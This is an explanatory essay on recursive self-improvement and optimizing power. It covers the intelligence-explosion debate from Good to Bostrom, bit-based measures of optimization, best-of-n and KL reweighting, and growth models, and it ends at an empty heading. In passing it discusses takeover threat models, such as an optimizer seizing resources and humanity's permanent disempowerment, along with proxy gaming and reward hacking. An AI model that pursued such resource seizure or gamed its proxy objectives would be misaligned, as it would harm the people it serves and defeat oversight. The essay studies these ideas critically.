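# Recursive self-improvement and optimizing power: what a more capable optimizer makes likely

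## What recursive self-improvement and optimizing power mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help make still better ones. An optimizer is anything that makes some outcomes more likely than they would otherwise be. Its optimizing power is a measure of how unlikely it would have been, without the optimizer, to get a result that the optimizer ranks at least as high as the actual one. Several writers combine the two ideas, arguing that AI systems that help improve AI systems could gain ever more power to steer events, and that the future would then depend on what those systems rank highest. Critics doubt that each gain would lead to further gains, and some who accept the growth in power doubt its predicted consequences.

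### Predicting the win without the moves

In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 games to 2.5, according to the history of computer chess in *Chess and Informatics*. Engines are now far stronger than any human player. Spectators watching an engine play a club member can confidently predict that the engine will win, but they can't reliably predict its moves, because if they could, they would play as well as it does.

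The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described this situation in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), with Kasparov as the strong player. Yudkowsky argues that believing Kasparov is better than another grandmaster means assigning more probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won. The belief doesn't predict which of the enormous number of winning positions will occur, but a single loss would still count against it. In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn but still knows where the car will end up. Both predictions depend on knowing the goal as well as the skill. If a strong chess engine were set to lose as fast as it could, its skill would be a reason to predict a loss.

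Suppose a club chess player is in a bad position and from there would win 1 game in 100, draw 9 and lose 90. This is the default distribution, the probabilities of the different outcomes if the optimizer does not act. If a chess engine takes over the position, it would win 85 games in 100, draw 12 and lose 3. This is the outcome distribution given what the engine does. The engine has moved probability from losses to wins, and the size of that shift, which the next section measures in bits, reflects its optimizing power.

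A preference ordering only ranks outcomes, such as a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. A utility function also gives each outcome a number, and these numbers can change which choice is best when the outcome is uncertain. In chess, a win usually scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, so a certain draw is better than a 40 percent chance of winning with a loss otherwise, which averages 0.4 points. Under football's scoring of 3, 1 and 0, the ordering is the same, but the gamble is better because it averages 1.2 points and the draw gives only 1.

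A proxy is a measurable target that stands in for the real goal. Captured pieces are a fair proxy for winning at chess, but an engine that counts only captures can take a queen offered as bait and be checkmated.

Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* raised a good objection. A pinball's path is also hard to predict, yet everyone knows that the ball will end in the hole at the bottom, which would seem to make gravity an optimizer. The best replies distinguish the two cases by how they respond to obstacles. If the hole is raised or blocked, the ball comes to rest somewhere else, whereas a driver who finds a street closed takes another route to the same destination. A gas spreading through a room isn't an optimizer either, because nearly all arrangements of its molecules are spread out, so the default distribution already puts almost all of its probability there. A thermostat is a weak optimizer,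 since it holds a room at 20°C through weather that nobody can forecast. The definition doesn't require a mind, and Yudkowsky counts natural selection as an optimization process.

Optimizing power is also not the same as intelligence. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) pointed out that wealth also lets people reach unlikely goals, and Yudkowsky answered that he did not mean the measure to equate intelligence with raw optimizing power in any one domain. A mediocre AI system with a large budget and access to many computers may shift the probabilities of events more than a brilliant one that can only answer questions about geometry.

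### From Good to Bostrom

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea that machines might improve themselves past human control to a 1951 text by Alan Turing and a 1959 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good. The best-known version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, making the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make."

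People often quote that sentence without its final condition, which Gizmodo includes, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1965, whether an intelligence explosion would happen was already a separate question from whether it would turn out well.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that soon after, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. "Soon after" means within decades, and every premise holds only absent defeaters, meaning disasters,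 unwillingness or deliberate prevention. Chalmers also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which faster computers design still faster computers but the designs get no cleverer, and either could happen without the other.

Good's reasoning supports a sequence of ever better machines, but it doesn't establish how large each improvement will be. If the first redesign adds 10 points of ability, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, every machine is better than the last, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points.

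Yudkowsky connected self-improvement to optimization in blog posts from 2008, which are collected with replies by the economist Robin Hanson in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He starts from the claim that the processes that did the optimizing on Earth have hardly ever rewritten themselves. Natural selection built cats and brains, but genes rarely altered how selection works (sexual recombination is one of the exceptions). Humans built science with brains of the same basic design as those of the first farmers. Discoveries made further discoveries easier, so results came faster and faster, while the optimizer producing them stayed much the same. With an AI able to redesign itself, the optimizer would change too.

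In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky put the change as an equation. With a constant optimizer, the level of achievement *y* is some function of time, *y* = *F*(*t*). With recursion, the equation becomes d*y*/d*t* = *F*(*y*), so the rate of progress depends on the level already reached. This equation doesn't guarantee an explosion. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can optimize itself and run faster afterwards, but it still produces the same translations, so a second pass gains nothing. Yudkowsky nonetheless expected that real recursion should either flatline or go "FOOM", with almost no chance of progress at a human pace, according to the summary of a 1 December 2008 post in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*. That is a strong claim about the shape of *F*, and Yudkowsky conceded in an earlier post that the comparison with evolution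 was only an analogy.

Hanson replied that the ability to change oneself need not bring the wisdom to make useful changes. His historical example is Douglas Engelbart, whose team built tools in the 1960s to help it build better tools, and in 1968 showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argues that its tools never made it radically productive, even at improving tools, because useful tools need thousands of small insights that usually build up across a large community. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. Hanson objected that if the definition of recursion either applies or doesn't, a loop can't be "not recursive enough", and on that narrow point he looks right. Whether a loop is strong enough is a matter of degree and has to be measured.

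Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider audience. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of its chapter on the subject, gives the central equation, in which the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter by applying effort. Bostrom called a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. "Optimization power" in his equation means the effort that goes into improving the system, whereas "optimizing power" as used above concerns what the system makes probable in the world. A laboratory can put a lot of effort into improving a model that has little effect on the world.

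### Who does the research

Most improvement in technology involves no loop of this kind. For example, engineers collect more data and train a better model, and the old model plays no part in the work.

When AI only assists with AI research, the self-improvement loop is partial. A model writes the training code or proposes experiments, while people decide what is worth trying and judge the results. The human share of the work limits the pace, so if people still do a tenth of it, in steps that must come one after another, even infinitely fast AI makes the whole job at most ten times as fast. Full automation removes that limit because AI systems choose the questions, run the experiments, judge the outcomes and build the successor. The supply of computing power is still a limit, and whether research speeds up then depends on quantities discussed with the growth models.

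Recursive self-improvement can happen across a whole company, with many separate tools each speeding up part of AI development. It doesn't require a program that rewrites its own code. A 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research center at Oxford, argued that self-transforming agents have no natural role in recursive improvement.

Systems can also be classified by what they change. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, adopt a scale that starts with self-modification, where a program alters its code without necessarily getting better, as some computer viruses do. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns. Strong recursive self-improvement raises the system's ability to improve itself. Zhang and colleagues place virtually all current self-improving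 language models at the weak level and find no deployed system that has convincingly reached the strong one. They classify individual systems, though, and a company whose models write the code that trains the next models may have a self-improvement loop even if none of its models has one on its own.

### Three claims that come apart

The full argument needs three claims. The feedback claim is that optimizing power contributes to its own growth. The concentration claim is that more optimizing power concentrates probability on the outcomes the optimizer ranks highest. The extremity claim is that those outcomes are extreme by human standards.

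The feedback claim can hold when the concentration claim does not. Two chess engines that improve by playing each other, with each gain by one forcing a gain in the other, could both soon beat every human, while a game between them stayed as hard to predict as it was at the start. The same could happen with AI systems whose owners want opposite things, or with a series of systems in which each generation pursues a different goal from the last. For a single optimizer with one stable ranking and no opposition, the concentration claim is nearly true by definition. It is an open question whether systems that get better at AI research become optimizers of that kind.

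An optimizer can also concentrate probability on certain outcomes without those outcomes being extreme. A perfect chess engine makes a win almost certain, but the result is just a won game of chess. Yudkowsky made a related point in his debate with Hanson, saying that a mind more powerful than everything around it may still leave people alone if its final values count against making them unhappy. Some theorists reply that even modest goals give a strong optimizer reason to seize resources, but that argument depends on additional premises.

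A system that never improved itself could still do extreme damage if people gave it enough control.

Earlier authors drew similar distinctions. *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) treats the "Explosion thesis" and the "Unfriendliness thesis" as separate positions, and Chalmers treats the relation between intelligence and value as a separate question. *Against the singularity hypothesis* divides the growth claim itself into claims that a quantity grows, that its growth accelerates, and that a break in human history should result. The division matters because evidence for one part is easily mistaken for evidence for the rest. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, adopt the rule that support for one step on a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path, and that greater capability does not by itself mean greater danger.

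### Extreme on whose scale

The claim that a powerful optimizer pushes the world to "the extreme of the value range" is ambiguous, because "value range" could refer to either of two scales. One is the ranking or utility function the optimizer uses to compare outcomes. The other is the scale on which people judge how good or bad outcomes are.

A system might rank possible worlds by the number of chess positions solved in them. In its top-ranked world, every available computer works on chess, and so does every factory that can build more computers. People would rank that world near the bottom. If the goal were capped at a thousand positions, a laptop could reach the top of the ranking, and people would have no reason to welcome or regret the outcome. If the system's ranking matched the human one exactly, its best world would also be the best for people, and more optimizing power would be good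 for them. The optimizer reaches the top of its own ranking in all three cases, so optimizing power alone does not determine how people would judge the outcome, which also depends on how the two rankings compare.

The human scale is also hard to apply, because people can rank the same outcome differently. Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses all meaningful influence over its long-term course, as an existential endpoint alongside extinction and irreversible collapse, though they allow that people could survive it and prosper materially. Someone who cares mostly about comfort might find that future tolerable, while someone who cares about self-government would rank it near the worst.

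### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can establish what follows from stated assumptions at any level of capability, including levels that nobody has built, but real systems may not satisfy those assumptions. Zhang and colleagues note that their theorem proves a certain kind of self-referential program can exist, and does not show that current language models contain one. Experiments can vary one thing at a time, such as how hard a model optimizes a proxy, and measure what changes, though usually on tasks much smaller and safer than the ones that matter. Researchers can observe the self-improvement loop in practice at AI companies, where staff, computing power and models all change at once and the company decides what outsiders see. Surveys can cover questions that experiments cannot yet test, such as the chance of an extremely bad outcome, but they record what informed people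 believe, and those people may share the same blind spots.

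## How optimizing power is measured and what more of it does to outcomes

In the bad chess position described earlier, the club player would win 1 game in 100 and the engine would win 85. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes a way to measure such a shift. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way to weigh them, which can be as simple as counting. The measure is the base-2 logarithm of the total weight of all outcomes divided by the weight of those that rank at least as high as the one that occurred. The logarithm keeps very large ratios manageable. Yudkowsky remarks that it would take far more than a trillion random shufflings of the letters in a book to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

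*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses the default distribution for the weights, which gives the result a plain meaning:

optimizing power of outcome *x* = −log₂ (default probability of doing at least as well as *x*)

If eight outcomes are equally likely by default and an optimizer gets the second-best, the default probability of doing at least this well is 2/8, so the optimizing power is 2 bits. The best outcome would give 3 bits and the worst 0. Each further bit halves the default probability of doing that well. Bits add across independent tasks because the probabilities multiply. For example, 2 bits in one task and 3 in another give a joint result with default probability 1/32, or 5 bits.

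Most actions can lead to several outcomes, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* averages the bits over those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the chess position, a win is worth 6.6 bits (default probability 1 in 100), a draw 3.3 bits (1 in 10) and a loss 0 bits. With 85 wins, 12 draws and 3 losses in 100 games, the engine averages 6.0 bits.

The club player averages 0.4 bits alone, rather than zero, because lucky outcomes also score bits. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to Optimization*, points out that even the middle state in a ranking scores one bit, and expects the difference in bits between two states to usually be the useful quantity. By that measure, the engine adds about 5.7 bits to the player's unaided score.

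### Two models of rising power

The measure scores a result but doesn't predict the distribution of outcomes a stronger optimizer would produce. That prediction requires a model of how optimizing power changes the probabilities of outcomes. Two such models are in common use, and both have become standard tools for adjusting language models.

Exponential reweighting multiplies the default probability of each outcome by e^(*b* × utility) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. The number *b* stands for the optimizer's strength. At *b* = 0 nothing changes, and as *b* grows the probability drains toward the top. For four equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1, 2 and 3:

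| Strength | Worth 0 | Worth 1 | Worth 2 | Worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| *b* = 1 | 3% | 9% | 24% | 64% |
| *b* = 3 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 5% | 95% |

The reason to use exponential reweighting is that it gives the best trade-off between expected utility and KL divergence, which measures how far a new distribution has moved from the default. KL divergence is the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of each outcome's new probability divided by its old one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof that no other distribution does as well. For any candidate distribution, expected utility minus 1/*b* times its KL divergence from the default equals a constant minus 1/*b* times its KL divergence from the reweighted distribution. KL divergence is never negative and is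 zero only when the two distributions are identical, so only the reweighted distribution reaches the maximum.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this trade as the core of many methods for adjusting language models. The unadjusted model supplies the default distribution, a reward score replaces utility, and the KL term keeps the adjusted model from losing abilities the unadjusted one had.

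The other model is best-of-*n*, which draws *n* outcomes from the default and keeps the one that ranks highest. On average, this gives about log₂ *n* + 0.83 bits, or 10.8 bits for a thousand draws and 20.8 for a million. To see why, take a random draw and find the default probability of doing at least as well. If ties are negligible, this probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so minus its natural logarithm is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The best of *n* draws has the largest of *n* such values. If these values were the lifetimes of *n* light bulbs, the first bulb would fail after 1/*n* on average, the next after a further 1/(*n*−1), and so on, so the last would fail after 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*n*. That sum is close to ln *n* + 0.577 nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits.

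The KL divergence of best-of-*n* from the default is at most log *n* − (*n*−1)/*n* nats, which is 5.9 nats (8.5 bits) for a thousand draws. Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is not always so, but that it is close to the true value when the same outcome is unlikely to appear twice among the draws. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-*n* picks the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and the divergence never exceeds log 2 (one bit), while the formula keeps growing with *n*.

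KL divergence also depends on its direction. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of *n* − 1 − log *n* for the reverse direction, which averages over the default distribution instead of the new one. For a thousand draws, the bound is 992 nats. It is so large because best-of-*n* makes ordinary outcomes extremely rare, and those outcomes dominate the reverse average.

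Both models reweight outcomes exponentially, but best-of-*n* uses the logarithm of an outcome's rank in place of its utility. It multiplies the probability of an outcome with rank *u*, meaning one that beats a fraction *u* of the default, by *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹. The models should therefore agree exactly if utility rises in proportion to log *u*. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that this is the only such case for a single draw with no ties. It also proves that for long sequences whose reward is a sum of local rewards, the per-step divergence between the two models shrinks to zero as the sequence grows, provided *n* rises exponentially with the length. A variant called Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples, comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal reweighting, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language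 Models* (2025).

Still, the choice of model can greatly change the estimate of how often a strong optimizer fails badly. A club player who could replay the lost chess position 189 times and keep the best result would win about 85 percent of the time, the same as the engine, and would practically never lose. If a win is worth 1 and a draw ½, exponential reweighting with *b* near 8.2 also gives 85 percent wins, but with 13 percent draws and 2 percent losses.

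### Extreme in rank is not extreme in value

Raising the number of draws, *n*, from a thousand to a million adds about 10 bits of optimizing power, regardless of the draws' values. How much those bits improve the outcome depends on the shape of the default distribution.

| Default distribution of value | Average best of 1,000 | Average best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
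| Standard normal | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Power law with tail exponent 2 | 56 | 1,770 |

On the bounded scale, the best of the first thousand draws is already close to the maximum. The figures for the normal distribution come from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). In that formula, the average best value depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) gives a simpler upper bound on the average best of *n* normal draws, the standard deviation times √(2 log *n*), which holds even if the draws are not independent. Going from a thousand draws to a million raises that bound only from 3.7 to 5.3 standard deviations.

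In the power law used here, the chance of exceeding a value *x* (for *x* of at least 1) is 1/*x*². Wealth, the usual example, roughly follows a power law, though its exponent varies. When the default probability of doing at least this well falls by a factor of 1,000, the value is multiplied by the square root of 1,000, or about 32. The same number of bits of selection improves the result by a thousandth on one scale and multiplies it by about 32 on another.

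More selection always concentrates probability on the highest-ranked outcomes, but whether it also makes the value of the result easier to predict depends on the shape of the tail. With normal draws, the middle half of results for the best of a thousand lies between about 3.0 and 3.4, and for the best of a million between 4.7 and 5.0, so the range narrows. With the power law, the middle half runs from 27 to 59 for a thousand draws and from 850 to 1,860 for a million, so the value becomes much harder to predict.

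Exponential reweighting moves the whole normal distribution up by *b* without changing its width, which uses *b*²/2 nats. With 5.9 nats, the same amount as best-of-*n* with a thousand draws, the average is 3.4, slightly better than the 3.2 from best-of-*n*. For the power law, no reweighted distribution exists for any positive *b*, because the exponential weights grow faster than the probabilities shrink and the total is infinite.

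Recording only which of two outcomes is better hides how much outcomes improve with more optimizing power. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of *n* draws beats a single fresh draw with probability at most *n*/(*n*+1). That limit is already 99.9 percent for a thousand draws, so these comparisons could hardly distinguish a thousand draws from a million, even if the best of the million were worth 32 times as much.

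Enormous optimizing power does not by itself imply an extreme outcome, even on the optimizer's own scale. That conclusion also needs a premise about the tail of the distribution of possible outcomes. How people would judge the same outcome is a separate question, as is what happens when the optimizer ranks outcomes by an inaccurate proxy.

### Choosing better and having more to choose from

Both models only move probability among outcomes that the default could already produce, however large *b* or *n* becomes. For example, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates exponential reweighting of a language model by sampling 8,192 responses to each prompt and reweighting those. Even the strongest reweighting can't produce a better response than the best one in the sample.

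Real optimizers often create new options as well as choosing among existing ones. A traveler can pick the fastest existing road, or build a bridge that opens a new route. An AI system that got better at research could likewise choose better among known designs, and could also invent new ones or acquire resources that make more outcomes achievable.

To compare the two kinds of gain, suppose the values of the options follow a standard normal distribution. The best of a thousand draws then averages 3.2. If an invention raises every option by 3 points, a single draw averages 3 and the best of a thousand averages 6.2. Reaching that average by selecting from the old options alone would take at least 280 million draws according to Nobel's ceiling, and the true number is in the billions. The difference is greater on a bounded scale, since selection can't exceed the maximum value of the old options.

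Bits are a poor measure of optimizing power when an optimizer creates new options. If the default probability of a bridge is exactly zero, then building one takes infinite optimizing power, and the KL divergence is also infinite. Assigning the bridge a tiny default probability avoids the infinity but makes the result depend on a guess. One in a trillion gives about 10 more bits than one in a billion, and nobody can tell which guess is better. New options also make forecasts based on past tails less reliable, because an invention may change the tail. The formulas only cover choosing among existing options, but creating new ones seems to me more important for whether self-improving AI leads to extreme outcomes.

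### Measured against what?

Most objections to the measure concern the default distribution. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the number mainly reflects the size of the problem space. For example, a program that prints a whole number and prefers small ones will print 0. If the default treats every printable number as equally likely, printing 0 counts as 33 bits on a ten-digit printer and 66 bits on a twenty-digit one, though the program does the same thing on both. The natural reply is that bits are comparable only when measured against the same default, and that a default of equally likely numbers seldom describes well what would have happened without the program.

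It is also hard to specify what would have happened without the optimizer. A car without a driver could be one that stays parked or one whose controls move at random until it soon crashes, and a mediocre driver looks far more impressive compared with the second. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) suggests choosing a fixed reference agent, possibly one that does nothing, and deriving the default outcome from its behavior.

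Altair accepts that there isn't always one correct default to measure against, and the measurement depends on which one is chosen. In one of Altair's examples, a rocket carries samples home from another planet. Its arrival is very surprising if the default allows the samples to be anywhere in the space between the planets, and less so if it includes only the paths that the rocket's fuel allows. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* found this unsatisfying because, in the commenter's view, working out that a taco is less likely to turn up in a desert than in Berkeley is nearly the whole problem that the measure was meant to solve.

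The objection is strong against absolute figures but weaker against comparisons, because no choice of default can give a lower-ranked outcome more bits than a higher-ranked one. The choice of default can, however, change which of two gambles scores higher.

One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that the more one knows about an agent, the less surprising its results become, so to someone who knew everything, nothing would be an optimizer. Altair replied that the measure is how surprising the result would be if no optimizer were present. A passenger on the way to the airport fully expects to arrive, but if random turns would get there once in a thousand trips, the driver still supplies about 10 bits. This answers the objection but requires removing the optimizer from one's picture of the world while leaving everything else in place. That is easy enough with a driver, though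 it's much less clear what to remove when the optimizer is natural selection or an AI system spread through a whole company.

A high score also does not show by itself that an optimizer was at work. Any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits if one decides afterwards that it was the preferred outcome. Yudkowsky's answer is that a hypothesis about a mind is justified only if stating what the mind wants and how powerful it is shortens the total description of what one observes. A reader corrected this by noting that if every optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do so well only once in 1,024 tries. One therefore has to compare how probable the actual result is with and without the optimizer.

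### Rankings, utilities and description length

A ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 9 and 10. An action that always gets the 9 scores 0.6 bits. A coin flip between the 10 and the 0 scores 0.8 bits on average, although its expected utility is 5 rather than 9. Maximizing expected bits is therefore a different goal from maximizing expected utility, and in this case it leads to the worse choice.

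*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* takes this as a reason to doubt measures based on rank alone. Nearly every realistic environment involves chance, and an ordering gives no general way to compare uncertain prospects. Averaging bits allows a comparison, but only by treating the bits as values, which amounts to assuming a utility function without arguing for it. Altair defends rank-based measures in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, arguing that utilities belong to agents that choose between gambles, whereas optimization in general only requires that a system's state moves up an ordering. Natural selection, for example, does not choose between gambles. This defense works for describing what happened, but predicting what a powerful AI system will choose under uncertainty requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another.

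Attempts to build utilities into the measure have run into trouble. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so adding 5 to all of them or multiplying them all by 10 leaves every choice the same. But multiplying by 10 also makes the gain in expected utility ten times larger, so a measure that reports this gain depends on the choice of units. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried a ratio instead, the fraction of the default expected utility, counted from the worst outcome upward, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. For the four outcomes worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, getting the best one scores 1 bit because it supplies half of the total, 3 of the 6 units.

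This version is unaffected by a change of units but depends on the worst outcome. Adding an outcome worth −1,000 that has no chance of happening raises the score for the best outcome from 1 bit to almost exactly 2, though an event that cannot happen should not change an optimizer's measured power. As the added outcome is made worse, the score under the post's definition approaches Yudkowsky's original rank-only figure, so the utilities stop making any difference. The post instead describes the effect as driving the score arbitrarily low.

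Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connects utility to bits by another route. An efficient code gives short descriptions to probable states and long ones to improbable states, as Morse code gives the common letter E a single dot. Wentworth turns a utility function into a probability model in which better states are exponentially more probable, and then uses the code that suits this model. With probabilities proportional to 2^utility, the outcomes worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 have descriptions of 3.9, 2.9, 1.9 and 0.9 bits. Each unit of utility saves one bit, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the expected length of the description. (The construction needs the probabilities to sum to 1, which is guaranteed when the number of states is finite.)

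The expected length is the entropy of the actual outcome distribution, which measures its unpredictability, plus that distribution's KL divergence from the model. If the entropy is fixed, an optimizer minimizes the expected length by making the world match the model as closely as possible. If the entropy can change, the optimizer can reduce the expected length further by putting all the probability on the outcome most likely under the model. This gives an average of 0.9 bits, compared with 1.6 for matching the model exactly.

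*Towards Measures of Optimisation* identified what limits this result as a measure of power. The number of bits that one action saves over another is the difference in their expected utilities, multiplied by a scale factor that can be chosen freely, so doubling all the utilities doubles the bits. The equivalence holds, and it may help theorists reason about goals in terms of information, but unlike Yudkowsky's bits, these bits don't measure how improbable an achievement was.

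### Power and effort

Computer scientists usually judge an optimization method by how many trials, how much time, and how much memory it uses. Readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that its formula includes none of these. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores far more bits of optimization.

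Yudkowsky replied that difficulty depends on who is searching, since a problem that stumps one mind can be trivial for another. He added that if having a known solution method meant a problem needed no optimization, then playing perfect checkers would need none, because a program can now do it. Another reader later distinguished power, which an observer sees from outside regardless of how the system works, from effort, which depends on the search method.

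In the discussion under *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), one participant argued that the measure already accounts implicitly for the resources a system uses, because a system that spends all its time calculating never changes anything. This is right when resource use affects the outcome, for example by making the system miss a deadline, but it doesn't cover expenses that leave the outcome unchanged, such as the electricity bill.

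The same optimizing power can take very different amounts of effort. With best-of-*n*, each additional bit takes twice as many draws, so 10 more bits take about a thousand times as many. A system that has learned where to look might reach the same outcome in a single attempt, and it would score the same number of bits.

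## Growth models: when self-improvement speeds itself up

AI systems can speed up AI research without the research continuing to accelerate. Whether it does depends on how much further progress each gain makes possible, which Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI system can use its abilities to develop larger computers, faster chips or better algorithms, which increase the abilities it can use in the next round. Yudkowsky asks whether the gains grow or shrink from one round to the next.

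His illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which started up in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom sets off the release of more neutrons, and *k* is the average number that one neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. The Chicago reactor reached 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the size of the return decides whether the reaction grows, and the delay has a large say in how fast. (Yudkowsky does not claim that AI research resembles uranium.)

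Yudkowsky calls the case where *k* is well below 1 an intelligence fizzle. For example, if gains grow only with the logarithm of the work invested, 1,000 units of work bring a gain of 6.9 units, and reinvesting those raises the next gain by less than 0.01. With *k* slightly above 1, AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up gradually. With *k* far above 1 and quick returns, a single system could get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky's evidence for the last case is human evolution, where the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. In a footnote, he calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

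### Three curves from one rule

Bostrom's rule, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to effort divided by difficulty, turns the question into an equation. Suppose the system supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its ability *A*. If the difficulty stays constant, d*A*/d*t* = *A*. If the difficulty rises with the square root of *A*, the right-hand side becomes *A*^0.5, and if it falls with the square root, *A*^1.5. All three are cases of d*A*/d*t* = *A*^*p*. Starting from *A* = 1:

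| Time | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 1.98 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

For *p* = 1.5 the solution is *A* = 1/(1 − *t*/2)², which grows without bound as *t* approaches 2. With *p* = 1 growth is exponential, and with *p* = 0.5 the percentage growth rate keeps falling. The first row shows that the three curves differ by only about 2 percent at time 0.2, so it is risky to predict the future from a chart of recent progress.

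Probably nobody in the field expects anything to become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the infinity as a sign that the equation must stop fitting before that date, though it could fit well over a large range of abilities first. It also argues that the infinity comes mostly from assuming that improvement is continuous. In practice, people or machines have to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. For example, if d*A*/d*t* = *A*² and *A* starts at 1, *A* becomes infinite at time 1. If improvements instead arrive once per unit of time, *A* goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, which is far faster than exponential growth but never reaches infinity.

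Growth can then reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time, the time for one trip around the loop, shrinks toward zero fast enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. If AIs working as researchers double the speed of computers in two years, they run twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on, so the total never exceeds four years. But building chip factories and training models take time, which sets a minimum generation time. With that minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time.

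### Two loops and one condition

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single quantity *A* with two, algorithmic efficiency and AI capability. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power. By one simple measure, based on the computing power needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2, it rose about 700-fold from 2019 to 2026. AI capability depends on algorithmic efficiency and on the computing power used for training.

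Efficiency affects its own growth through two feedback loops. In the direct loop, past discoveries may speed up researchers by supplying better tools, or slow them down by having used up the easy ideas. In the core loop, higher efficiency produces more capable AI, which finds further improvements.

The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. Elasticities multiply along a loop and add across loops. Suppose a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises the pace of discovery by 0.3 percent directly and also raises capability by 0.5 percent, and each 1 percent gain in capability raises the pace by 1.2 percent. The core loop then contributes 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and adding the direct 0.3 gives a total elasticity of 0.9. Because the total is below 1, efficiency keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. If each 1 percent gain in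 capability raised the pace by 1.6 percent instead, the total would be 1.1 and the growth rate would climb.

Acceleration is self-sustaining when the total, which corresponds to *p* in the simple rule, exceeds 1 while human labor, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct loop alone has been well below 1, which is why steady progress there has taken ever more researchers. Studies of software also point to a value below 1, so the core loop would have to raise the total above 1. Full automation of research does not guarantee that it will, although Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

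### Where the loop can stall

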